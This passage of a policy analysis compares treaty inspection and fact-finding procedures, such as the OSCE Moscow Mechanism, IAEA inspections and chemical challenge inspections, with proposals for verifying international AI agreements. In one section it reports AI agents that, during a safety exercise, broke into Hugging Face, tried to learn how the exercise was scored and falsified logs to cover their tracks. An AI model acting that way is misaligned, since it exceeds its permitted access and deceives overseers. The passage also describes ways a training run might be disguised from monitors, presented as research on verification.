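States created the Moscow Mechanism in 1991 to investigate human rights problems in the countries that now form the OSCE. A state can invite experts to examine its own conduct, or other states can ask it to do so. If it refuses, a requesting state can send investigators anyway with the support of five others. The requesting state needs nine others if it alleges a particularly serious threat and wants to skip the preliminary steps. Benedek (2025), who has carried out three of these investigations, stresses in *The Moscow Mechanism of the OSCE* that nobody can block the process.

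The accused state has six days to choose an expert. If it does not, the accusers' expert works alone and must report within two weeks. The accused state can add comments before the OSCE's Permanent Council discusses the report. The report does not need the Council's approval, and the OSCE normally publishes it after the discussion.

*Human dimension mechanism*, from the OSCE's human rights office (ODIHR), lists 17 invocations of the Moscow Mechanism up to January 2026. ODIHR's *Ukraine appoints three experts following the invocation of the OSCE Moscow Mechanism* (2026) adds another in May, for a total of 18. Russia's invocation over NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which is included in this total, is doubtful because Benedek found no report from it and some sources do not count it.

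| Period | Invocations | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1993 | 4 | War in the former Yugoslavia (two); Estonia's and Moldova's own laws |
| 1994–2017 | 3 | NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia; Turkmenistan; Belarus |
| 2018–2021 | 2 | Chechnya; Belarus |
| 2022–May 2026 | 9 | Russia's conduct in Ukraine (six); repression in Russia; Belarus; Georgia |

The Moscow Mechanism's rules hardly changed between the years when states rarely used it and the years when they used it often, so the ease of invoking it cannot by itself explain the increase. Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave governments far more to investigate, and the OSCE's other tools stopped working. According to the Security and Human Rights Monitor, the OSCE normally needs all its members to agree, and it had to close its field missions in Ukraine when Russia would not extend their mandates. States turned to the Moscow Mechanism because it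 didn't require Russia's agreement.

States also made clever use of the rules in the six invocations of the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism over Ukraine. Because the alleged crimes took place on Ukrainian territory, Ukraine could act as the inviting state, choose all three experts and give them access. An OPCW technical assistance visit works on much the same principle. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *OSCE Moscow Mechanism Report* (2026), Ukraine opened its territory each time and Russia never took part.

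In the most recent Ukrainian case, 41 states asked experts in May 2026 to examine Russia's treatment of Ukrainian children. Libertatea's *Aproximativ 1,6 milioane de copii din teritoriile ucrainene ocupate sunt supuși militarizării* reports that the team worked in Ukraine from 6 to 11 June without Russia's cooperation. Kravchenko's *The OSCE Moscow Mechanism has recognized that Russiaʼs militarization of Ukrainian children* reports that by July the team had concluded that the militarisation of children was a systematic state policy that could amount to a crime against humanity.

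The team could do this from outside Russian-held territory because children and parents who had left could describe what happened. An expert also investigated Belarus in 2011 without the government's cooperation, but a 1993 mission on Serbia and Montenegro failed because the Yugoslav government would not cooperate. Investigators can work from outside when witnesses can leave and documents circulate, but this would be much less useful for finding a hidden store of nerve agent.

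The accusing states also run less risk of an embarrassing result. They set the expert's task, and if the accused state doesn't take part, they choose the only expert. That expert may be scrupulous, and the rules don't dictate the findings, but the arrangement is easier to attack as biased than an OPCW inspection. A report is useful even if the accused state ignores it. The Latvian Foreign Ministry's *Invocation of the OSCE Moscow Mechanism* notes that international courts may use the information, and Benedek's report on Belarus led to a coalition of human rights groups that collects evidence of crimes there.

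### Nuclear and landmine powers that states rarely use

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not making them. If it cannot settle a question through its ordinary inspections, it can request a special inspection, including at a site the country has not declared. The agency's director general makes the request, so no government has to accuse another.

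The IAEA has still used this power very rarely. In 1992 Romania's new government asked for a special inspection to clear up the secret separation of a small amount of plutonium under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. The request embarrassed only the fallen regime. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, which set off an international crisis. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's governing board reported North Korea to the Security Council, but the inspectors did not get into the sites.

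The agency has a milder alternative in countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens inspectors' access beyond declared nuclear material. It can ask to visit a site at short notice to check that a state's declarations are complete, without having to accuse the state of a breach. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that inspections of suspect sites happen much more often under these protocols because they are politically much easier to request.

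The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines lets its members vote by a majority to send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts. The experts can enter the accused state after 72 hours' notice and stay for up to 14 days. No such mission is on record. A member must first seek clarification through the UN Secretary-General and then win enough support for a meeting, and by then the dispute is public.

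Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an on-site inspection would need the votes of at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members. The lack of inspections is not evidence of how that rule works, because the treaty is not in force. The treaty can take effect only after 44 named countries ratify it. Baker counted eight that had not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. For now, a network of about 300 sensor stations monitors for tests from a distance.

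### What a database of 99 mechanisms can tell us

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements, which participants in a research event analysed in April 2026. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) counts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) also counts 99, but in 33 treaties, and neither page explains the difference.

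The database classifies each mechanism by who inspects: the parties, a body the treaty created, or an existing outside organisation. It also records whether the agreement is bilateral, how much access inspectors get, and whether they are checking a first declaration, an update, a challenge or the completion of a task. In 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, the parties inspect each other. Of the 38 multilateral mechanisms, 53 per cent rely on the parties, 26 per cent on a new body and 21 per cent on an outside one.

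Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this pattern to the difficulty of coordinating inspections among hundreds of pairs of states. That is probably right for a treaty with 193 members. The 30 states in the CFE treaty managed this coordination, although NATO did much of it.

International bodies make up 21 per cent of the mechanisms but carry out nine of the 13 challenge verifications, according to Chennery and colleagues. The analysis counts provisions in treaty texts, not how often anyone used them, so a chemical challenge inspection that no state has requested counts as much as a procedure in regular use. The finding suggests that negotiators tend to give challenge inspections to neutral inspectors, but it can't show whether this makes states more willing to request them.

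Andersson Sundén and colleagues also claim that states do not invoke challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. Russia's support for Assad fits that explanation. But no state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention of a country without such a protector either, and governments regularly inspected Russia itself under the CFE treaty.

### Which features go with use?

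| Procedure | Vote needed to start? | Does a request imply suspicion? | Must the team enter the accused state? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document inspection | No | Usually not | Yes | About 90 a year, 1992–2012 |
| CFE inspection | No | Usually not | Yes | 2,351 by November 1995 |
| Nuclear visit under an Additional Protocol | No | Not necessarily | Yes | Much more frequent than special inspections |
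| Moscow Mechanism | No, but several states must act together if the accused refuses | Yes, except when a state invites scrutiny of itself | No | 18 invocations |
| Chemical challenge inspection | No | Yes | Yes | Never |
| IAEA special inspection | No | Yes | Yes | Very rare |
| Landmine fact-finding mission | Yes | Yes | Usually | None on record |
| Test ban on-site inspection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaty not in force |

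States regularly use fact-finding procedures in which entry is routine or investigators can work without entering the country. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention meets neither condition, because the team must enter the accused state and every request is an accusation. This pattern is more consistent with states fearing retaliation, or a report that clears the accused, than with their objecting to the voting rules. Allowing states to start a procedure without a vote is clearly not enough to get it used, because the Convention allows this and the Moscow Mechanism also did during the years when it was rarely used. Requiring a vote does not always prevent use either, since the UN Human Rights Council has set up many commissions of inquiry.

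Quotas probably make governments more willing to request inspections, because they provide a reason to ask other than suspicion and limit how many inspections the other side can request in return. Without that limit, reciprocity may discourage requests, as it seems to under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Reciprocity also doesn't have to be complete, since the United States inspected other countries under the CFE treaty without opening any of its own territory to inspection.

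Eight procedures are too few to separate these causes statistically, especially because quotas and low stigma usually occur together. The procedures also cover different things, and a tank regiment is much harder to hide than a flask of poison. Comparisons within one institution are more reliable. The IAEA's special inspections and its visits under Additional Protocols involve the same agency and similar sites, and the Vienna Document's inspections and emergency meetings involve the same governments. In both pairs, states or inspectors use the less accusatory procedure much more often.

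Even these comparisons do not show how much quotas increase governments' willingness to inspect one another. Governments may have accepted inspection quotas for tanks partly because they already wanted to inspect one another after the Cold War. A quota of no-fault visits to undeclared chemical sites would be a better test, but the members most worried about such visits would have to agree to it.

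## Who would investigate a disputed breach of an AI agreement?

No international AI agreement publicly known by late November 2026 gives a government the right to inspect another country's laboratories or data centres. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which countries began signing in 2024, relies on its members' own reports and on meetings between them. If China and the United States accused each other of breaking a promise about AI, each could rely only on diplomacy, its own intelligence and whatever the other chose to disclose.

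### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that their talks in Switzerland earlier that year had gone badly. Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

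In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify, or what each side would tell the other.

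In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, the US and China would each first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. Even then, a government that received a report would have no right to check it.

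In mid-November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still listed the channel among the aims of the next talks, so it was apparently not yet running (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He mentioned other safeguards but no inspections. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

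### Company pledges and European law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Its signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that this wording compels nobody to act. The companies do say they "will" meet regularly to set standards. No foreign government is a party, so none could complain of a breach.

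Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, evaluate the models and impose fines. These powers apply to companies, including American and Chinese ones that do business in Europe, but they don't entitle European officials to enter a government AI facility in Nevada or Inner Mongolia.

A global body to oversee AI has only been proposed. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement asking UN members to consider creating one that would set standards, make verification possible and convene governments whenever an AI system passed an agreed level of capability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that 22 leaders endorsed the statement. It is not binding, and the United States and China, where most of the leading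 developers are based, did not sign it.

### A draft treaty with challenge inspections

The most detailed proposal for investigating a suspected breach comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with notes on its precedents. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

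The draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need roughly two years to reach the banned amount. A government that wanted to cheat quickly would need a much larger hidden cluster. Article X of the draft provides for challenge inspections of sites suspected of housing one.

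Any treaty member could request an inspection from the Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The Council could ask for more information, approve the inspection or take no action. It could also consider an inspection based on analysis by the treaty's permanent staff, so a government would not always have to make the accusation.

Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but approval would require consensus on the Council, which reverses the convention's most important voting rule.

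| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may request an inspection? | Any member | Any member; the Council may also act on staff analysis |
| What vote does it need? | None; three-quarters of the Council can stop it | Agreement of every Council member |
| May the accused vote? | No | Yes, if it is on the Council |
| When must inspectors get in? | Within 108 hours of landing, for an undeclared site | Within 24 hours of the Council's decision |
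| May they search people leaving? | No | Yes |
| Who chooses the team? | The Director-General | Accuser and accused must both approve it |
| How many inspections may there be? | No limit | 20 a year in each member's territory |
| How soon must a state answer a request for clarification? | 10 days | 5 days, after acknowledging it within 36 hours |

The draft is stricter than the chemical convention once an inspection begins. The 24-hour deadline leaves less time to remove evidence, and officials from a member state could inspect people as well as vehicles leaving the site. But the United States or China could stop any inspection of itself. Either could also reject the proposed inspectors. The treaty's staff would keep lists of approved inspectors, which might prevent some disputes over who is chosen.

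Together, the two powers could order an inspection of any other member, which would have a vote only if it had joined the Council. The rule is therefore weakest against the two countries most able to train a forbidden system.

One argument for giving the United States and China each a veto is that the treaty would achieve little without both, and neither would probably join if the other could send inspectors into its military laboratories at will. Copying the chemical weapons rule exactly would also be awkward, because it bars the accuser and the accused from voting. If the United States accused China, a two-member Council would have nobody left to vote, and under a red-light rule the inspection would go ahead automatically.

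Negotiators could also set a quota of inspections that each member has a right to without a vote, as European armies did. The draft already limits each member to 20 inspections a year, and the quota could be some of those. Negotiators would have to agree on the number. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. This was one of several disagreements, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which most needed inspections.

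### Where the suspicion would come from

The draft relies on national intelligence agencies to find hidden sites. Each member would gather intelligence through satellites, intercepted communications and other remote means, and would promise not to interfere with other members' collection or deliberately hide activity from it. A division of the treaty's staff would collect what governments chose to share. Scher and colleagues recognise that intelligence services would have to trust this division to protect their sources.

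Another clause makes that trust hard to earn, because it requires the staff to give the United States and China all the information they receive, unfiltered. Read literally, it would send an American tip about a hidden Chinese data centre straight to China. Elsewhere the draft requires the staff to protect state secrets, so the negotiators would have to decide which duty takes priority.

Whistleblowers are the other main source of information. A technician who has seen a secret training run, for example, might be able to tell inspectors which building to enter. Governments would have to protect employees, contractors and researchers who reported a violation, along with their families, and offer them asylum. The staff could disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for challenge inspections has no comparable protection.

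### What happens if the Council cannot agree

Article XI of the draft lets the Council require extra monitoring, make a violator give up its chips or call for sanctions. These decisions also need consensus, so the Council could not find the United States or China in breach unless that country agreed.

Article XII of the draft allows much more drastic action with fewer checks. On credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack or bomb the facility. Washington could therefore attack a Chinese data centre without Beijing's consent, though it would need that consent to inspect one. The attacking member should try other measures first unless time is short, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

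Scher and colleagues hope their short deadlines would persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting. That might work when the accused is a smaller state. But in a dispute between the two powers, the Council could deadlock immediately, and the accuser would have to either drop the matter or attack based on evidence nobody else had checked.

### Inspectors, sensors and an atomic agency for AI

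Other researchers have focused on how to tell whether a country is complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If one layer failed, another might still catch a violation. Much of the technology still needs to be built or tested.

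The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists contributors from more than 20 institutions, including Stanford, Harvard and the Technion. MIRI is one of them, so the report and the draft treaty are not entirely separate efforts.

In a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., November 2026), Chinese and Western researchers discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They want to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. This would help in a dispute, since investigators can test "no run at this site exceeded 10²⁴ operations" far more easily than "this country develops AI responsibly". The methods vary in maturity, and the researchers think governments and companies still have to find arrangements that both countries would accept.

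Proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would combine such methods in one organisation. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals. Their draft would monitor declared AI chips in a similar way. The IAEA also helps its members use nuclear energy peacefully, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that an AI body could likewise attract members by sharing safe applications.

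The agency could request access without waiting for one government to accuse another, as the IAEA can with special inspections. A state could still refuse, as North Korea refused the IAEA in 1993. Sensors in declared data centres would reveal little about an undeclared one.

### Five ways to organise an inquiry

Governments could adapt the procedures they already use to investigate alleged breaches of weapons treaties and the laws of war. Each option in the table is assumed to follow its closest existing model or proposal.

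| Option | Who starts it? | Who can block it? | Who enters? | How are secrets protected? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing inspectorate | Any member | A large Council majority on the chemical model; either power on the MIRI model | Permanent or pre-approved inspectors | Managed access and a duty of confidentiality | The governing council |
| Roster of experts on call | The UN Secretary-General, after a government's report | The state that controls the site, by refusing entry | Experts whom governments have nominated | Terms agreed with the host | Experts report facts; governments judge |
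| Help at the affected state's invitation | The state that suffered the harm | The body that would send the experts, by declining | Outside experts, in the host's territory only | The host chooses what to hand over | Experts report facts; governments judge |
| Bilateral commission | Either government | The other, by refusing to answer or give access | Nobody, unless both agree | Each side controls its own disclosures | Both together, or nobody |
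| National inquiry checked by outsiders | The government or company responsible for the system | The same government or company | Its own investigators and the outsiders it accepts | Confidentiality terms and redactions | The investigators; outsiders may publish their own view |

Of the five options, only a standing inspectorate could give inspectors a right to enter a suspect site against the host's wishes, but it would also be the hardest to negotiate. A roster would be cheaper to maintain, but AI specialists with current knowledge mostly work for the companies under suspicion or their rivals, and an accused government could object to experts from either.

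Inviting outside experts would suit an incident with a victim. VOA reports that, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Australia could ask experts to examine the portal and confirm what had happened, much as Germany sought outside help when it was treating Navalny. The experts would still need the developer's records to learn why the agent had acted, and those would normally be in another country. A secret training run may have no victim, so there would be nobody to invite them.

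A bilateral commission is closest to what China and the United States have begun. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, proposes a coordinating group with several subgroups, including one for consultation and review after an incident. Officials, technical specialists and industry representatives would take part, and existing military channels would handle incidents involving military AI. Such a commission could explain an accident that both governments wanted to understand, but if one of them was lying, it could do little more than record the disagreement.

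### What the Hugging Face inquiry adds

The fifth option has a recent precedent. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI then found that its agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August OpenAI published a report on the incident, as did two outside organisations: METR, which tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

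METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR also counted more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged among the agents, and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the exercise was scored. For this, METR needed records from OpenAI's systems of what the agents had done and written. Neither outside organisation had the legal power to demand those records, so OpenAI could have refused them access or chosen other reviewers.

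The inquiry is still useful evidence because a developer opened sensitive records to outsiders within weeks of a serious incident, and the outsiders published under their own names. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that independent auditors could check whether companies comply with limits on how they develop and release AI. If a government wanted to show that an attack by its country's AI was an accident, it could invite reviewers from the victim's country to conduct a similar inquiry.

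Investigators would need to check the records for accuracy. According to VOA, the agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Hugging Face had its own records, which OpenAI did not control, and investigators could compare them with OpenAI's. A hidden training run might leave no outside records to compare.

An inquiry between hostile states might also have to prove responsibility against a denial. METR and Redwood did not have to, because OpenAI had already accepted that its agents were probably responsible. A credible outside report could help OpenAI reassure its customers and regulators, whereas an accused government may have nothing to gain from the truth. It could hand over selected logs, keep the engineers away from interviewers and treat foreign experts as spies, and its own courts would be unlikely to stop it.

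## Would AI challenge inspections be used more, and find more, than chemical ones?

A government might accuse another of hiding a data centre, or of using a declared one to train a forbidden model. These accusations would need very different evidence. Inspectors who reached a hidden data centre would find rooms full of chips, which the accused government would find hard to explain. At a declared data centre, where chips are expected, inspectors would have to work out what the chips had been used for.

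### Could a government hide a data centre?

Large data centres are expensive, stay in one place and use a great deal of electricity. Scher and colleagues, relying on judgement rather than a trial, consider sites with more than 100,000 H100 chips hard to hide and think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

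*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each new one from the factory to a declared site. Missing chips would give other governments grounds for suspicion, though the shortfall wouldn't show where the chips had gone. Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to trace.

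Scher and Thiergart worry most about distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites. A government might use several data centres with 5,000 chips each, and an accuser that named only one would find only part of the evidence.

Once inspectors had the right address, though, they would find hidden chips much more easily than a flask of nerve agent. Ten thousand H100s would fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each. The MIRI draft treaty allows an undeclared group of chips no more powerful than 16 H100s, so inspectors could establish a breach by counting only a few servers. The owner would be very unlikely to remove the other servers in a day while foreign officials searched vehicles at the gate.

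### How quickly could a forbidden run finish?

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so suppose also that they achieve 40 per cent of their full speed:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

A run of 10²⁵ operations would take 29 days, and a run of 10²⁴ would take 69 hours. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* puts the largest runs in 2024 at about 10²⁵ operations.

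Under the chemical timetable, a host that gets the minimum 12 hours' notice before inspectors land has up to 120 hours to let them in after learning which site they want to see. The MIRI draft allows 24 hours from the Council's decision. The table assumes that the run begins at the start of each period.

| Size of run (operations) | Time on 10,000 chips | Rule in the MIRI draft | Finished within 120 hours? | Finished within 24 hours? |
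|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 42 minutes | Larger runs need approval | Yes | Yes |
| 10²³ | 7 hours | Limit for further training of models that predate the treaty | Yes | Yes |
| 10²⁴ | 69 hours | Limit for training new models | Yes | No |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | Banned | No | No |

A 24-hour deadline is therefore an improvement, but it leaves little margin. Scher and colleagues assume faster computation when they set their chip limit, with 50 per cent utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed. On those assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours. The draft also sets no deadline for the Council to decide on a request. The United States and China both sit on the Council, so either would know about a request before the 24 hours began. An accuser that asked for clarification first would give the other side five days to reply, long enough to finish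 the run.

The margin would also shrink over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a 69-hour run would take less than eight hours after two years. The draft lets the treaty's staff propose lower limits, but these would not slow the chips down.

Continuous monitoring would make much more difference at declared sites, where the draft provides for permanent checks using inspectors, cameras and sensors. If these raised an alarm six hours into the 69-hour run, the run would be only 9 per cent complete. Under the chemical rules, by contrast, monitoring at the gate may not unreasonably hamper a site's normal operation (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). It also covers vehicles, but a finished model can leave through a network cable.

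Mark Daley, a Canadian computer scientist, argues in War on the Rocks that finding a forbidden run after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". But inspectors who found a hidden data centre a week late could still confirm the breach and prevent the next run, even if they could not recover every copy of the model.

### What could inspectors prove after a run had ended?

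Sarin leaves residues that chemists can find years later, but an operator can delete a training run's files in minutes. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, inspections would probably need chips with tamper-evident logs to detect unauthorised training. These logs record each chip's activity and reveal any later alteration.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The operator records what every chip did, and inspectors check whether enough time is missing to hide a forbidden run. They can test the record by repeating some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The 69-hour run uses about 690,000 chip-hours, less than 1 per cent of the 87.6 million that 10,000 chips have available in a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the year's chip time to rule out one such run.

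Electrical measurements could provide a separate check. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software was 97 per cent accurate at identifying whether the chip was training an AI model, running a trained one or doing non-AI work, even with previously unseen AI models. An operator would find it harder to falsify readings from the inspectors' own sensor than those a chip reports about itself.

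Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use. When the disguises were new to the software, it detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of them, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the hardest. An extra rule raised that figure to at least 98 per cent, but they designed the rule for that disguise, so a new one might defeat it. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The 69-hour run would therefore take between four and nine days, giving inspectors longer to catch it.

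These results are encouraging, but they come from a single chip running fairly small models, whereas a large run links thousands of chips. If the same error rate applied, reading each of 10,000 chips once would mislabel about 300, so inspectors would need repeated readings to avoid constant false alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method for recognising training from a whole data centre's electricity use, but its tests used simulated data because real measurements were unavailable. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of another difficult case, in which an operator declares that chips are serving users but the chips also do some training.

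*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes methods designed for thousands of chips working for several months, longer than either run in the example. It predicts that operators could evade chip-based and sensor-based checks until researchers make substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin sooner, and they could reveal a training run even after someone had deleted the files, because engineers would remember it.

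### Would governments still avoid making requests?

The reasons governments have avoided chemical challenge inspections apply unevenly to AI.

| Reason for avoiding a request | Hidden data centre | Forbidden run at a declared data centre |
|---|---|---|
| A clean report could clear a guilty state | Weaker, if the accuser names the right site | Stronger, unless reliable logs exist |
| Evidence could disappear before inspectors enter | Weaker, because thousands of chips are hard to move | Stronger, because files are easy to delete or move |
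| The request could expose an intelligence source | Weaker if satellites can see the site | As strong, because the tip would probably come from an insider or a hacked network |
| The accused could make a request in return | As strong, unless a quota makes visits routine | As strong, unless a quota makes visits routine |
| A badly run first inspection could damage the treaty | Weaker, because counting chips is simple | Stronger, because the methods are new |
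| Other responses are quieter or stronger | As strong, since sanctions and sabotage remain available | As strong, since sanctions and sabotage remain available |
| Long disuse makes a request look extreme | Absent at first | Absent at first |

Fear of espionage would probably be a greater obstacle to AI inspections than to chemical ones. A spy who sees a chemical plant's equipment still has to build a plant, but one who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model itself. The chemical rules let a host log off its computers and cover them, but AI inspectors would be there to examine the computers. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors at approved training runs from taking away data or storage devices. If challenge inspectors had to follow the same rule, they could not send their evidence to an outside laboratory as chemical inspectors can.

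Military data centres would be especially difficult to inspect. The draft suggests that foreign inspectors might have less physical access to sensitive sites, with automated monitoring used instead. That would make the treaty easier for generals to accept, but a government planning to cheat would have good reason to do so at those sites.

The main suspects would also be the strongest members, with the most power to resist an inspection or punish an accuser. Inspections could still happen. Scher and colleagues point out that the START I nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Each power wanted to see the other's missiles badly enough to open its own bases. An AI agreement would need a similar bargain, since neither power could impose inspections on the other.

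### How likely must inspectors be to find a breach?

As with chemical weapons, a request for an AI inspection is worth making only if inspectors are likely enough to find a breach if there is one. With the invented values from the earlier calculation, an accuser that is 90 per cent sure of a breach needs inspectors to have about a 50 per cent chance of detecting it.

That chance depends on choosing the right site and on finding proof there. If the accuser has a 90 per cent chance of naming the right data centre, inspectors need a 54 per cent chance of finding proof inside. They would probably do better at a hidden site, where finding the chips would be proof. At a declared site, the accuser already knows the address, but without reliable logs the inspectors might have very little chance of proving that a run took place.

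The favourable result for hidden sites assumes that intelligence agencies can find them. Counting chips in a known building requires no new technology, but nobody has tested chip tracking at the scale of a treaty. For declared sites, a favourable result would also require secure logs, reliable sensors and a data centre that both sides trust to rerun their work. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the verification methods they examined needed years of research. The 2026 experiments reduced uncertainty about sensors, but they did not test the methods against a government determined to cheat.

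### Which changes would make inspections more useful?

A quota of visits would address the political problem most directly, because no one would have to make an accusation. A few countries with large data centres could exchange an agreed number of visits each year, as European armies did.

But quotas would achieve little without logs. Suppose a country has 100 declared data centres and inspectors visit 20 of them at random each year, the most the draft allows. They have a 1-in-5 chance of choosing the site of a forbidden run, but only about a 1-in-630 chance of being there during the 69 hours it lasts. If every site kept a complete log for the year, the inspectors' chance of finding evidence could approach 1 in 5.

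Automatic triggers would remove the need for an accuser. The parties could agree in advance that a broken seal, a gap in a log or an unexplained rise in power use leads to a visit within hours. No government would have to reveal a source or decide whether an accusation was worth the trouble. The parties would need to make the trigger sensitive enough to catch short runs, but not so sensitive that inspectors are sent to investigate ordinary faults.

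The draft contains a similar rule. If the treaty's staff cannot establish that chips are doing only permitted work, the owner must switch them off. Because uncertainty means losing the use of the chips, the owner has an incentive to keep the monitoring equipment working. But the United States or China could veto the staff's decision, so the rule would be least reliable in a dispute between them.

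Inspectors from both countries could work in a single team, which would make its findings harder to dismiss as one side's propaganda. The accused country's right to reject team members could cause delays when time is short, so the two governments could choose inspectors by lot from the draft's approved lists. A joint team would still bring foreign officials into sensitive buildings, so it would improve the report's credibility more than it would protect the host's secrets.

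Tests that give only a yes-or-no answer could help protect secrets. A trusted machine would examine the logs or repeat a sample of the work, then report whether the operator had exceeded the limit, without revealing the model or its training data. The OPCW's software similarly reports only whether a sample contains a listed warfare agent. Both governments would need to inspect the machine beforehand, because the accuser would not trust the answer if it thought the host had rigged the machine.

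Even these answers could leak information over time. Daley warns in War on the Rocks that a series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. He cites work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but he considers it unproven that a full system could withstand a hostile state. The parties could limit how often inspectors ask questions and how long they keep the answers, but inspectors could then detect less.

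A penalty for refusal would make an inspection worth requesting even when it might not detect a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself and as grounds for presuming a more serious one. Honest governments also sometimes refuse inspectors, for instance to protect a military secret, so the first penalty should probably be modest. Daley proposes a graduated scale that includes closer inspection and loss of access to the other side's market. The parties would have to agree on these penalties in advance, because the draft's consensus rule would let the accused power veto any new ones.

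| Change | Main problem it addresses | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
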